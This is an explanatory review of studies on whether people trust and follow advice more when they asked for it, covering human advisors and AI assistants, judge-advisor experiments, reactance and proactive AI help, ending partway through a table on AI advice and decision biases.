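# Trust in answers people asked for and in answers they did not ask for

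## What does it mean to trust an answer because one asked for it?

A requested answer, which researchers call "solicited," is one that a person or system gives because the recipient asked for it. An unsolicited answer is given without a request. People often say they trust an answer more when they asked the question themselves. Whether asking has this effect is still unclear, and direct tests have produced conflicting results. The question matters for advice between friends and for AI assistants, which can either wait to be asked or volunteer information.

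Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant about getting home, and the assistant replies, "The last train leaves at 23:10." On another evening, the same sentence pops up unprompted while the traveller is writing an email. The assistant used the same timetable both times, so the sentence is equally likely to be right. Yet the traveller heads straight for the station after the reply and double-checks after the pop-up. On the first evening the traveller had asked, but they also didn't know when the last train left, needed to know, and had chosen this assistant over the railway's own website. Any of those could explain the difference, even if asking had no effect.

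### Trust, reliance and credulity

Trust here means believing that a source or an answer is likely to be right. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for ratings. Reliance means acting on the answer, so researchers have to measure it by watching what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and argue for distinguishing trust from reliance, because either can occur without the other. A person may rate a system highly just because it tends to agree with them, or rely on a system they distrust because they have to. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people may rely on a system for reasons that have little to do with believing it, such as saving time or finding out what it can do.

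The gap between ratings and behaviour is large in practice. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was right in 11 cases. Afterwards they filled in a trust questionnaire. Their trust scores correlated only weakly with how often they had accepted the suggestions (r = 0.25), accounting for about 6 percent of the differences in acceptance. People who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust, but they followed the suggestions about as often as everyone else. A survey showing that people prefer answers they requested is therefore weak evidence about what they will do with those answers.

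Credulity is accepting an answer more readily than the evidence for it warrants, so someone who firmly believes a timetable that is almost never wrong is not credulous. Some of the extra trust that people place in answers they asked for may be reasonable too.

To tell good reliance from bad, an experimenter has to know which pieces of advice were correct:

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
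|---|---|---|
| The advice is correct | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

One instance of over-reliance doesn't prove that a person is credulous. If a source is right 19 times in 20, a sensible person will follow it and will occasionally be wrong as a result. The aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how often the source is right. If asking for an answer makes people more likely to accept it whether or not it is right, then asking reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, and whether people end up better off depends on how often the source is wrong.

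Counting how often people accept advice can also overstate their reliance on it, because the count includes people who already agreed with the advisor. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants' final decisions matched the AI suggestion about 73 percent of the time. But the half of participants who had to decide before seeing the suggestion switched only about 35 percent of the time when it contradicted them. For this reason, in nearly half of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers scored only the cases in which the person's first decision differed from the advice.

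### The judge-advisor experiment

The judge-advisor experiment, the standard method for studying advice, centers on recording a first decision. The participant, called the "judge", first estimates a quantity, then sees an estimate from an advisor, who may be a person or an algorithm, and gives a final estimate. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (Wang and Du, 2018), participants looked at six photographs of a glass filled with coins and guessed the number of coins in each. They then saw each photograph again with their own guess and an advisor's number, and guessed once more.

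The usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a judge first says 100 coins, the advisor says 200, and the judge settles on 130, the weight is (130 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.3. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. In the first of three studies by Wang and Du, the average was 0.24, so people stayed much closer to their own guess than to the advisor's. The average was 0.51 when the experimenters described the advisor as a trained expert and 0.20 when they described the advisor as a novice, but the expert's numbers were also more accurate.

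The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. Wang and Du treated such cases as missing. A few judges move away from the advice or overshoot it, which gives values below 0 or above 1, and researchers commonly reset these to the nearer limit. Averages can also mislead, because people often keep their first estimate and sometimes adopt the advice entirely, so an average of 0.3 may not describe any one person.

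A bigger limitation is that the weight of advice measures how far someone moved, not whether they should have. The judge who went from 100 to 130 has a weight of 0.3 regardless of how many coins the glass holds, but the move cut the error from 80 to 50 if it holds 180 and raised the error from 10 to 40 if it holds 90. To draw conclusions about over-reliance or credulity, an experimenter has to combine the weight with the accuracy of the advice.

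Researchers have a well-developed method for measuring reliance on advice, but they have mostly used it to study advice that people did not ask for. Judges in these experiments typically get the advice whether they want it or not, though they may know it is coming. Wang and Du point out that their own results concern unsolicited advice and may not carry over to advice that people seek. The pattern is similar in research on AI. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made a decision first and the experimenters then showed them the AI's advice.

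The method also fits chat assistants badly. Ibrahim and colleagues note that it requires clearly separating the user's contribution from the system's, which is hard when a conversation runs over many turns and people may use one sentence of a reply and ignore the rest. Experiments with generated text therefore need other measures, such as how closely someone's finished text resembles the AI's.

### Why everyday comparisons mislead

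If people follow answers they requested more often than answers that came unasked, asking may not be the cause. The gap could be a selection effect, meaning that the people who ask already differ from those who don't.

The most obvious selection effect is doubt, because people ask when they are unsure. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* summarises recent studies in which low confidence was associated with more information-seeking, whether or not the person's first answer was accurate. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, reports that overconfident people ask for less advice from both humans and AI systems. Doubt also makes people move further towards the advice they receive. In the first coin study by Wang and Du, each extra point of confidence on a scale from 0 to 6 was associated with a weight of advice about 0.07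 lower, holding trust in the advice constant.

Together, those findings mean that people can give requested advice more weight than unrequested advice even if asking has no effect on them. For example, doubtful people might give advice a weight of 0.5 and confident people a weight of 0.2, whether or not they asked for it. If only the doubtful people ask, the average weight of requested advice will be 0.5. The average will be lower for advice that everyone gets without asking, because confident people also receive it.

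People also choose to ask sources they already trust. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had 200 people write plans for four events, such as a staff retreat and a camping trip. Participants could press a button to get a plan from an AI model, and they did so for 81 percent of the events. Before each event, they rated their confidence in the AI and in their own planning. They were more likely to press the button if they had more confidence in the AI, and less likely if they had more confidence in themselves. Anyone who compared askers with non-askers only afterwards would find that the askers trusted the AI more, and could easily conclude that asking had caused this trust, when it was there before the answer arrived.

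A requested answer also tends to fit better, because it addresses what the person wanted to know when they wanted to know it, whereas the content and timing of a pop-up are guesses. The traveller who reads about the last train while writing an email may ignore the message because it is useless just then, without doubting it. In everyday life, requested and unsolicited answers usually differ in what they say. Colombatto and colleagues removed most of this difference by fixing the prompt in advance, so that participants could not tailor the question, but ordinary use of an assistant has no such control.

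### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The remedy is to hold the answer constant and vary only whether the person asked for it. Each asker has a partner who receives the same answers, word for word and at the same points in the task, without having asked. Learning researchers call this a yoked design. Markant and Gureckis (2014) used it in *Is it better to select or to receive?* to compare people who chose which examples to study with partners who saw the same examples in the same order.

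*Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface* explains how to test whether learners who choose their own practice do well because they choose better material. If that is the reason, partners given the same material should do equally well. If the choosers still do better, the freedom to choose must have contributed something. Similarly, when an asker and a partner receive the same advice, its content can't explain any remaining difference between them. *Do it yourself* (2025) offers a useful baseline by arguing that, for a perfectly rational learner, evidence is equally informative whether the learner produces it or watches someone else produce it, as long as it tests the hypotheses the learner cares about.

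The design is weakest on that condition about hypotheses, because the answer fits the asker's need but may or may not fit the partner's. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* describes the same difficulty in teaching, where help that a system tailors to one student may suit the paired student only by coincidence. It helps to match the partners first, as *An In Vivo Study of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses* did by pairing students with similar pretest scores before giving both the same sequence of problems.

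For trust in answers, a good version would run roughly like this:

1. Everyone works on the same questions and records a first answer and a confidence rating for each.
2. The experimenter assigns people at random to a group that may ask for answers or a group that never gets the option.
3. Each asker's answers go to a partner with a similar first answer and similar confidence on the same question.
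4. Some answers are correct and some are wrong, in proportions that do not depend on who asked.
5. Both people give a final answer and rate how much they trust the one they received.

Each person who asked for advice should be compared with someone who had no chance to ask, because turning advice down may itself change people. In the event-planning study, participants who declined the AI's plan ended up more confident in their own ability, so they make a poor baseline.

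An experiment needs both correct and wrong answers to show whether asking makes people more credulous or better at judging answers. In an invented example, askers accept 80 percent of the correct answers and 50 percent of the wrong ones, while their partners accept 60 and 30 percent. Asking has raised acceptance by 20 points for both kinds of answer, and askers are no better than their partners at telling right from wrong. If asking had raised acceptance of only the correct answers, that would be a reason to encourage it. An experiment that supplied only correct answers couldn't distinguish these outcomes.

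Few studies come close to this design, but the event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues do. In the first study, people could request an AI's plan for each event, and when they did, 53 percent of their submissions were near-copies of it. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 new people to see the AI's plan or to work alone, and 25 percent of submissions from those shown the plan were near-copies. Selection must explain some of that gap, since the 53 percent leaves out every event for which people declined help. But selection of that kind probably doesn't explain all of it. People in the first study requested the plan for 81 percent of events. Even if they had seen it for the rest and copied nothing, the overall share of near-copies would have been about 43 percent, still well above 25.

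The rest of the gap could come from asking, or from other differences between the studies. The second group were different people, they had to plan one event unaided before seeing any advice, and their AI text lacked two more steps than the text in the first study. The gap appears in copying, but confidence in the AI after the task did not differ reliably between the studies. Because every AI plan in both studies was missing at least one important step, there were no sound plans for comparison, so there is no way to tell whether the people who asked had become less discerning or just more willing to copy.

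## Do people follow human advice more when they asked for it?

People tend to rate advice more highly when they asked for it, or at least agreed to hear it. It is less clear that they follow it more, because few studies of human advice observe what people do with the same advice when they asked for it and when they did not.

Any gap between the two could also arise in two ways. Suppose people give requested advice a weight of 0.5 and unrequested advice a weight of 0.3. If they give 0.3 to advice that arrives without any social pressure, then asking increases the weight, which would raise the worry that people are credulous about answers they requested. If they give such neutral advice 0.5, then asking adds nothing and people are penalising advice that somebody pushed on them, which would mean that good advice goes to waste when nobody asked for it.

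### Permitted, volunteered and imposed advice

*Advise with Permission?* (Van Swol, MacGeorge and Prahl, 2017) reports two studies comparing people's reactions to permitted, volunteered and imposed advice. A friend's advice about your job application is permitted if the friend asks whether you want to hear it and you say yes, volunteered if the friend gives it without asking, and imposed if the friend offers it, you decline, and the friend gives it anyway.

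In the first study, participants thought imposed advice was worse than permitted or volunteered advice and were less inclined to act on it. Permitted and volunteered advice differed much less, and participants had a stronger intention to use permitted advice only when the task was highly personal. The second study, of non-students, reproduced these results but found a wider gap in favour of permitted over volunteered advice. The researchers also tested whether it matters if the advisor says "you", which earlier work had linked to confrontation and criticism, and found no consistent effect.

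All of these results are ratings, and even the intention to use the advice is a person's prediction of their own behaviour. Permitted advice also differs somewhat from requested advice, because the advisor offers it and the recipient only agrees. The most reliable difference in the two studies is between advice given despite a refusal and other advice, so it may have little to do with asking.

Asking permission before giving advice may improve people's ratings of the advice more than it changes their behaviour. Asking permission is partly a courtesy, and Vu, Li and High (2025) found in their meta-analysis, *Advice Response Theory*, that politeness matters more for how good people think advice is than for whether they intend to follow it. Their intentions depend more on what the advice says.

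### Reactance

The standard explanation for why people resist imposed advice is reactance, a theory that the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966. According to the theory, when people believe they are free to choose and a message seems to threaten that freedom, they feel driven to restore it. The threatened option looks more attractive to them and the source of the message looks worse, and they may pick the option partly to show that they still can.

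Brehm thought reactance could occur even when a message tells someone to do what they already wanted to do. In his example, Mr Smith usually plays golf on Sundays and occasionally potters in his workshop. One Sunday his wife tells him he has to play golf because she needs him out of the house, and the workshop becomes much more appealing to him. Brehm also found stronger reactance when a restriction felt personal, like an order from a boss, than when it was impersonal, like a shop running out of an ice cream flavour.

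In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) tested reactance theory's claim that people given advice first perceive a threat to their freedom and then react against it. In a web experiment with 955 people, that sequence fitted the data better than the alternatives.

*Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) provides the best-known evidence that unrequested advice can backfire when people make choices. In its first experiment, 130 students read taste scores and calorie counts for four granola bars. Two were clearly better than the others. Bar C tasted best, and bar A tasted slightly worse but had far fewer calories. The students then read a recommendation from either a health magazine or someone who had taken part in a taste test at a shopping mall.

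When the magazine strongly recommended bar C, 71 percent of students chose it, compared with 93 percent when the magazine strongly recommended against it. The taste tester's opinion made almost no difference (60 and 59 percent). The students ignored the taste tester's warning, but the magazine's warning made them more likely to choose the bar.

In the second experiment, all 90 students read the magazine's opinion of bar C. Some believed they might receive the bar they chose, and others believed they might receive one at random. Among students warned against bar C, 95 percent chose it if their choice counted, compared with 44 percent if it didn't. Reactance predicts this difference, because a choice with no consequences leaves little freedom to defend. Students whose choice counted may also have cared more, and Fitzsimons and Lehmann accept that their first two experiments can't rule this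 out.

The last two experiments therefore measured how prone each student was to reactance, using statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me." When the magazine warned against bar C, 79 percent of the more reactant students chose it, compared with 36 percent of the less reactant ones. In a version with cars and a motoring magazine, the figures were 92 and 52 percent. How much students cared about the product made no detectable difference in either experiment.

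So not everyone defies advice. In the third experiment, the less reactant students tended to follow the magazine's advice, with 63 percent choosing bar C when the magazine recommended it and 36 percent when it didn't.

These results are valuable because they record choices, not ratings, but they can't show that asking would have helped. Nobody in the four experiments requested a recommendation, and students who had looked up the magazine's verdict themselves might have gone against it just as often. The experiments also had no group that chose without a recommendation. The closest substitute is the students who heard from the taste tester, 59 to 69 percent of whom chose bar C. The first experiment had only about 16 students per group, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

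### Loss of face, and wanting advice without asking for it

Advice can embarrass people as well as threaten their freedom. Sociologists and linguists use the word "face" for the self-image people try to maintain in front of others. Positive face is the wish for approval, including the wish to seem competent, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Telling someone "You should back up your files" can threaten both, because it implies that they hadn't thought of it and tells them what to do.

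Asking for advice removes much of the interference, but it can also be embarrassing because people have to admit they don't know something, so they often want advice without asking for it. For a master's thesis, *The Effects of Solicitation of Advice and Want for Advice*, Paik (2014) surveyed 128 first-year graduate students to separate wanting advice from asking for it. Each student recalled one occasion when they had received advice and rated it on scales from 1 to 5.

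| Average rating | Wanted it and asked | Wanted it but did not ask | Neither wanted it nor asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the advice | 4.56 | 4.46 | 3.66 |
| Threat to positive face | 2.01 | 1.39 | 2.23 |
| Threat to negative face | 1.34 | 1.22 | 2.12 |

In Paik's study, students who wanted advice and asked for it did not find it statistically significantly more helpful than those who wanted it but hadn't asked, though they felt more embarrassed. Those who hadn't asked gave reasons such as shyness, pride and the belief that graduate students should be independent. Students found advice much less helpful only when they didn't want it. Those who felt imposed upon tended to rate the advice low, but embarrassment was unrelated to the ratings once Paik accounted for feeling imposed upon.

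Memory may exaggerate this pattern, because students may remember advice as unwanted if it was useless and as welcome if their problem went away. The three groups also recalled different advice from different people, and only about 5 percent of the students Paik invited took part.

In a later article, *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes*, Paik combined another survey with a study of hypothetical scenarios. People who received unsolicited advice found it less useful than people who received solicited advice did, and were less likely to say they would act on it. But this held only when recipients were not already open to advice. Again, Paik measured only ratings and intentions.

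If Paik is right, many everyday comparisons mistake the effect of wanting advice for the effect of asking for it, because people mostly ask for advice they want. But the traveller from the previous section might be glad of a message about the last train that they hadn't asked for, and a student at a compulsory meeting with an adviser may ask for advice without wanting any.

People can also ask for advice more or less directly. Goldsmith (2000), whose research Paik built on, distinguished six ways advice can come up in conversation. At one end the recipient asks outright, and at the other the advisor speaks up unprompted. In between, the recipient might mention a problem or announce a plan. People who read sample conversations thought the advice showed more respect for the recipient's competence when the recipient had disclosed a problem or announced a plan than when they had asked directly,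 so hinting may let people get advice without the embarrassment of asking.

### Self-threat and suspicion at work

An offer of help can upset people even when they are free to refuse it. Suppose a manager stops at your desk and offers to go over your slides. You hadn't asked, so you wonder why the manager is offering and conclude that the slides must look bad. The feeling that an offer of help casts doubt on your competence is called self-threat. You can protect your opinion of yourself by turning the offer down or by deciding that the manager isn't good at making slides.

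In *When Helping Hurts Helpers*, Harari, Parke and Marr (2022) tested this account by comparing "reactive" help, which follows a request, with "anticipatory" help, which comes before one. Recipients found unrequested help more threatening, especially from someone of higher status, and were less likely to accept it. They also thought less of the helper's performance and of their relationship with the helper. According to Maryland Smith's *When Helping Hurts the Helpers and How to Avoid It* (2021), the evidence includes two experiments with a simulated workplace, one in which workers reflected on help they had received, and a field study of consultants at a multinational firm. Bosses did not have the same negative reaction when a subordinate offered to help them.

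The researchers found that helpers can soften the threat by presenting the help as part of an exchange, such as a favour that the recipient has already earned or can repay later. This changes what the offer implies about the recipient without changing the help itself, which supports the idea that the implication was the problem. (Whether people feel this kind of threat when a machine offers help is a separate question.)

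Self-threat is a poor indicator of trust in the answer, though, because someone can think the manager's suggestions are probably right and still refuse them. Refusing help also differs from rejecting advice, because accepting help can mean giving up some control over the task.

For that reason, Blaine Landis, Colin Fisher and Jochen Menges restricted their research to advice. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Tainted suggestions* (2021) describes their three studies of nearly 900 workers: staff at three British marketing agencies, full-time employees in the Netherlands, and Americans recruited online. The Dutch employees reported on the advice they received over two working weeks. The American study was an experiment that varied whether the advice was solicited and whether it came from a friend or a co-worker.

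Landis and Fisher attribute the difference to how people judge the advisor's motives. People who asked for advice know why it was given, while those who didn't ask have to guess. In an essay for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landis and Fisher report that people's guesses included that the advisor wanted to take control, show off, undermine them or help. Recipients more often saw self-serving motives behind unsolicited advice and kinder ones behind solicited advice, and these judgements shaped how much they used the advice, learned from it and improved their performance. Friendship with the advisor did not reduce the suspicion.

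Unlike embarrassment, suspicion about motives can be a good reason to doubt an answer. A colleague who wants to look clever may give worse advice than one who wants the project to succeed. It is unclear whether the employees' suspicions were accurate. Discounting unsolicited advice at work is sensible if that advice is more self-serving, but otherwise employees lose useful information.

### Expecting advice is not requesting it

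Someone who asks a question usually expects a reply, so part of the apparent effect of asking might come simply from expecting one. People who know that advice is coming may treat their first estimate as provisional, whereas they may defend it if they think they have finished.

In *The advice less taken*, Rebholz and Hütter (2022) tested this in five judge-advisor experiments with 2,019 people. Participants estimated quantities such as the carbon footprint of a product or the number of objects in a photograph. Some had good reason to expect the advice and others did not. The last column gives the weight of expected advice minus the weight of unexpected advice, in percentage points.

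| Experiment | People | What people with low expectations knew | When the advice came | Difference in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Nothing about a second round | After all the first estimates | −1.0 |
| 2 | 292 | There would be a second part, with no details | After all the first estimates | −1.6 |
| 3 | 119 | A 20 percent chance of advice on this item | Straight after each estimate | +4.6 |
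| 4 | 297 | A 20 percent chance of advice on this item | Straight after each estimate | +2.3 |
| 5 | 1,111 | A 20 percent chance of being in the group that gets advice | After all the first estimates | +0.2 |

The differences were statistically reliable only in experiments 3 and 4. In those experiments, the same people faced both conditions, with an 80 percent chance of advice on some items and a 20 percent chance on others.

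In the first experiment, there was a hint of an effect among participants who had not filled in a questionnaire about their feelings. They gave expected advice about 7 points more weight when it was moderately far from their own estimates. Rebholz and Hütter designed the second experiment to check this and found no such effect. They suspect that making all the first estimates in one block forces people to treat each question as finished before moving on, which would cancel the benefit of expecting advice. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Expecting advice did not make people's final estimates detectably more accurate in any of the five experiments.

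The five experiments don't test the effect of requesting advice, because no participant asked for any. Expecting advice is different from requesting it. Commuters expect station announcements they never requested, and someone who posts a question on a forum may get an answer after they have stopped expecting one. Expectation is only one part of asking, which also involves doubt and the choice of a source, and its effect in these experiments was between 0 and 5 points.

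The experiments reveal a limitation of standard research on advice. Judges usually know that advice is coming, so the average weight they give it may slightly overstate the weight people give to unexpected advice.

### Asking for advice on a game show

People who ask for advice can give it a lot of weight. In *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024) analysed five seasons of a Norwegian television show in which a contestant answers questions such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours. To win a round, the contestant has to get closer to the truth than the average viewer playing at home. During the game, the contestant can ask for another estimate once from friends or family, once from celebrities in the studio and once from viewers in their home town. Each request follows the same steps as a judge-advisor experiment.

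The 49 contestants gave the advice an average weight of 0.58, compared with 0.39 in a meta-analysis of advice studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite. They adopted the advice completely 22 percent of the time and ignored it 12 percent of the time.

Asking may not explain the difference, because much else about the show was unusual. The prize could reach about $10,000, hundreds of thousands of people were watching, and the advisors in the studio usually explained their reasoning. The questions were also so strange that contestants had little reason to trust their own estimates. In one earlier laboratory study, people gave advice on difficult questions a weight of just over 0.5, even without such a large prize or audience. The home-town estimate averaged the answers of many viewers, so it deserved more weight than one person's guess.

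Løhre and Halkjelsvik checked whether contestants gave advice more weight when they freely chose to ask for it. In the early rounds, contestants could take advice or save it. By the end, most had advice left over and effectively had to use it. If choosing freely increases the weight of advice, the early advice should have counted for more. The average weight of advice was 0.54 in the first five rounds and 0.59 in the last round, so there was no sign of this effect.

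This is weak evidence against a bonus, however. Contestants rarely asked for advice in the early rounds, and even those who had to use up their advice at the end still requested it. The larger sums in later rounds could also have hidden a bonus, although across final rounds the size of the prize was unrelated to how much weight contestants gave the advice. The show offers no comparison with advice that contestants never asked for.

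The extra weight didn't improve accuracy much either. Contestants' final estimates were off by 22 percent of the answer scale on average, the same as if they had ignored the advice. Contestants and advisors usually erred in the same direction, so moving towards the advisor's estimate rarely brought contestants much closer to the right answer.

### A bonus for asking or a penalty for being told?

The ratings mostly suggest a penalty, which seems to depend more on whether people wanted the advice than on whether they asked for it. In Paik's survey, students who wanted advice rated it only 0.10 points higher if they had asked for it. Among students who hadn't asked, those who didn't want the advice rated it 0.80 points lower than those who did. *Advise with Permission?* also found a clear dislike of imposed advice, which fits this interpretation.

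The best evidence that people respond more favorably to advice because they asked for it or agreed to hear it comes from two findings. In the second study by Van Swol and colleagues, people preferred advice given with their permission to volunteered advice. Employees also attributed kinder motives to colleagues who gave solicited advice. Neither comparison had a neutral condition, so the ratings could reflect either a liking for advisors who wait for a request or permission, or a dislike of those who don't.

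The evidence is too thin to show whether people follow advice more when they asked for it. The granola bar experiments recorded choices and the expectation experiments recorded estimates, but nobody in either asked for advice, while everybody on the game show did. The workplace research comes closest to answering this because it compares how much people used solicited and unsolicited advice. Outside its one experiment, though, employees chose whom to ask and when, so a selection effect could account for some of the difference.

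An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a group that receives advice automatically, under a rule that applies to everyone. Automatic advice doesn't suggest that somebody doubts the recipient's competence or wants to show off. If people who ask give the same advice more weight than this group does, then asking increases the weight people give to advice. If the two groups give it equal weight, and only people who received advice after declining it give it less, then the whole difference comes from people discounting advice they had declined.

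## Do people rely more on AI answers they requested?

People say they are more willing to accept help from an AI system when they asked for it. In several experiments, however, AI advice affected people's decisions more when they had not asked for it, even when the advice was wrong. Both results can be true because unrequested advice also reaches people who would never have asked.

A pop-up from a computer program might seem free of the social pressure that makes people resist unrequested human advice. The program has no career to advance, and it may show everyone the same message. If people discount unrequested advice mainly because they suspect the advisor's motives, they should discount it less when it comes from a program.

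### What people say about unrequested AI help

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a client presentation. In one version, the worker opens ChatGPT and asks for help with ideas for the next meeting, and ChatGPT agrees. In another, a message from ChatGPT pops up and offers the same help. The other two versions replaced ChatGPT with a colleague named Taylor. Each participant read and rated one version.

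| Average rating | Threat | Willingness to accept help | Expected gain in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 | 5.79 |
| Taylor, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 | 5.44 |
| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 | 5.31 |
| ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 | 5.08 |

Participants were less willing to accept ChatGPT's help when they had not asked for it, and they felt more threatened by it. Unrequested help felt about equally threatening from ChatGPT and Taylor, but the increase over requested help was only a third as large for ChatGPT, because people already felt some threat when they asked it for help. Harari and Amir suggest that the custom of returning favours makes it easier to accept a colleague's help, and that no such custom exists with a machine.

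How much people expected the helper to improve their performance is the rating closest to trust here. For ChatGPT, this rating was 0.23 points lower when the help was unrequested, a smaller drop than the 0.52 points for willingness to accept the help.

In a second experiment, 571 workers read about PPointAI, a fictional add-on for PowerPoint. It either waited for a request, offered help and asked whether to go ahead, or announced that it had already drafted a presentation. Average willingness to accept help was 5.38 after a request, 4.88 after an offer and 5.08 when the draft was already made. Asking first did not make workers feel less threatened either (2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the draft, a difference that could easily be chance).

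This seems to conflict with Van Swol and colleagues' evidence that people prefer human advice given with their permission. But recipients in that research had agreed to hear the advice, whereas people reading about PPointAI had only received an offer, which may be enough to suggest that they are struggling.

Harari and Amir argue that self-threat makes people reluctant, but in their data it seems to be only part of the reason. In their model of the first experiment, each extra point of threat is associated with a 0.42-point drop in willingness. ChatGPT's pop-up raised threat by 0.33 points, which would account for roughly 0.14 of the 0.52-point drop in willingness. Annoyance at the interruption could explain some of the rest. Participants also rated threat and willingness in the same sitting, so people who disliked the pop-up for some other reason may have called it threatening afterwards.

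The scenarios also don't separate asking for help from wanting it, since someone who types a request evidently wants help, while someone who gets a pop-up may not need it. No participant saw or acted on an actual answer, and Harari and Amir acknowledge that they measured intentions, not behaviour.

Two smaller studies of imagined scenarios found much the same. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) reported that 135 participants were less willing to accept AI help they hadn't requested. They also found it more threatening than help they had requested, and this difference was greater when the task mattered to a person's identity.

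Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024), in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, asked 92 people to imagine an assistant taking over a programming task. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction was 4.23 when the programmer had asked for help and 3.14 when the assistant had stepped in unasked. People also felt less competent when it stepped in unasked, especially if they considered themselves knowledgeable about AI.

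The wording may explain some of this. The assistant that stepped in criticized programmers by telling them it had noticed they were taking longer than usual, whereas programmers who asked for help said this about themselves. In both versions, nobody would review the finished code, so participants were deciding whether to hand over a whole job rather than whether to believe an answer.

People don't always prefer to ask for AI help. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, gave 66 people Rush Hour puzzles, in which players slide cars around a grid to clear a path for a red one. Players started each puzzle with $3 and lost money for the time they took and the help they used. In one mode, they pressed a button when they wanted the AI to make some moves. In the other, they set a timer beforehand, and the AI stepped in if they sat idle for that long. They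 performed about equally well in both modes but rated the AI more favourably with the timer.

Help from the timer was not truly unsolicited, because players set the timer themselves. They agreed to the help in advance and didn't have to ask each time. The AI always made the best available moves, so the experiment can't show whether either mode makes people too willing to accept bad help.

People also respond to how well unrequested help fits what they are doing. *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that offers suggestions when a story writer stops typing. In one of the paper's studies, ten writers engaged with these suggestions much more when the system used their typing and editing patterns to infer what they were doing, such as planning or revising. Some of the apparent preference for asking may therefore be a preference for relevant help, though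 ten writers are too few to establish this.

### Who falls for misleading advice?

In a large randomised experiment, Nair, Gressel and colleagues (2025, *To Solicit or Not to Solicit?*) found that misleading AI advice fooled a smaller share of people who received AI help only on request than of people who received it unasked. The on-request group also engaged with the advice more critically. These results count against the idea that asking for advice makes people credulous. Nair and colleagues consider them important because many AI products complete people's text without waiting for a request.

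The finding is good evidence that the way an AI system delivers its advice changes how often people make mistakes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of asking, because people who can ask for help can also choose not to, and those who don't ask never see the misleading advice. The on-request group may have done better because they judged the advice more carefully, or because fewer of them saw it. They may also have worked on the problem before asking, and so had their own answer to compare with the AI's.

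### Trust per answer and total influence

These explanations involve different quantities. Trust per answer is how likely people are to follow an answer once they have seen it. (Strictly speaking this is reliance, since it counts what people do.) Total influence is the share of all the people facing a decision, including those who never saw the answer, who follow it:

total influence = share of people who see the answer × share of those people who follow it

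In an invented example, 100 people can ask an AI system for its answer to a question, and none of them would have chosen that answer unaided. Thirty ask, and 80 percent of those follow the answer, so it influences 24 people. Another 100 people see the answer automatically and half follow it, so it influences 50.

The people who asked were more likely to follow the answer they saw, but the automatic answer influenced about twice as many people. A wrong answer misleads 24 people when they have to ask and 50 when it appears automatically, and a right answer helps the same numbers. This could reconcile the ratings with the finding by Nair and colleagues, since people can think more highly of answers they requested even though an assistant that waits for requests misleads fewer people overall.

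The result depends on how many people ask. If people followed the answers at the same rates, help on request would have more total influence if more than 62.5 percent of people asked, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

The example also works if asking has no effect and the whole gap is a selection effect. Suppose the 30 people who ask would follow the answer 80 percent of the time however it reached them, and the other 70 would follow it about 37 percent of the time. The automatic answer then influences 24 of the 30 and 26 of the 70, for a total of 50, as before. Researchers could check for this by asking everyone whether they want the answer and then randomly choosing who sees it.

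### AI advice and four common biases

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), from the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies behavioural science to public policy, tested whether AI advice helps people avoid familiar errors of judgement. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind most chatbots.) The online experiment divided 3,793 British and American adults into four groups. One group had no AI. The "click for" group could choose to open a chat with an assistant named Pip, and the "shown" group got Pip's advice by default. In the last group, Pip asked questions to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

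BIT tested four biases by giving people different versions of the same decision:

- Sunk cost: You have booked a hotel room for a club meeting, and then a better room becomes available free. More people stick with the hotel if they have already paid $300 than if they have paid a $30 deposit, although they can't get the money back in either case.
- Outcome bias: You are a taxi driver and take a route that makes 11 percent of drivers late, instead of one that makes 15 percent late. More people switch to the worse route next time if this one trip went badly.
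- Anchoring: You say whether the number of babies born in the US each day is above or below a random number, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimate it. The random number pulls people's estimates towards it. The correct answer is about 9,900.
- Decoy effect: You choose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a $125 bundle of print and online access. Half of participants also see a print-only subscription for $125, which is clearly worse than the bundle but can make the bundle look like a bargain.

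The table gives the size of each bias, calculated from BIT's regression results. A person unaffected by the irrelevant detail would score zero.

| Difference between the two versions | No AI | "Click for" | "Shown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: share keeping the hotel (points) | 29 | 23 | 16 |
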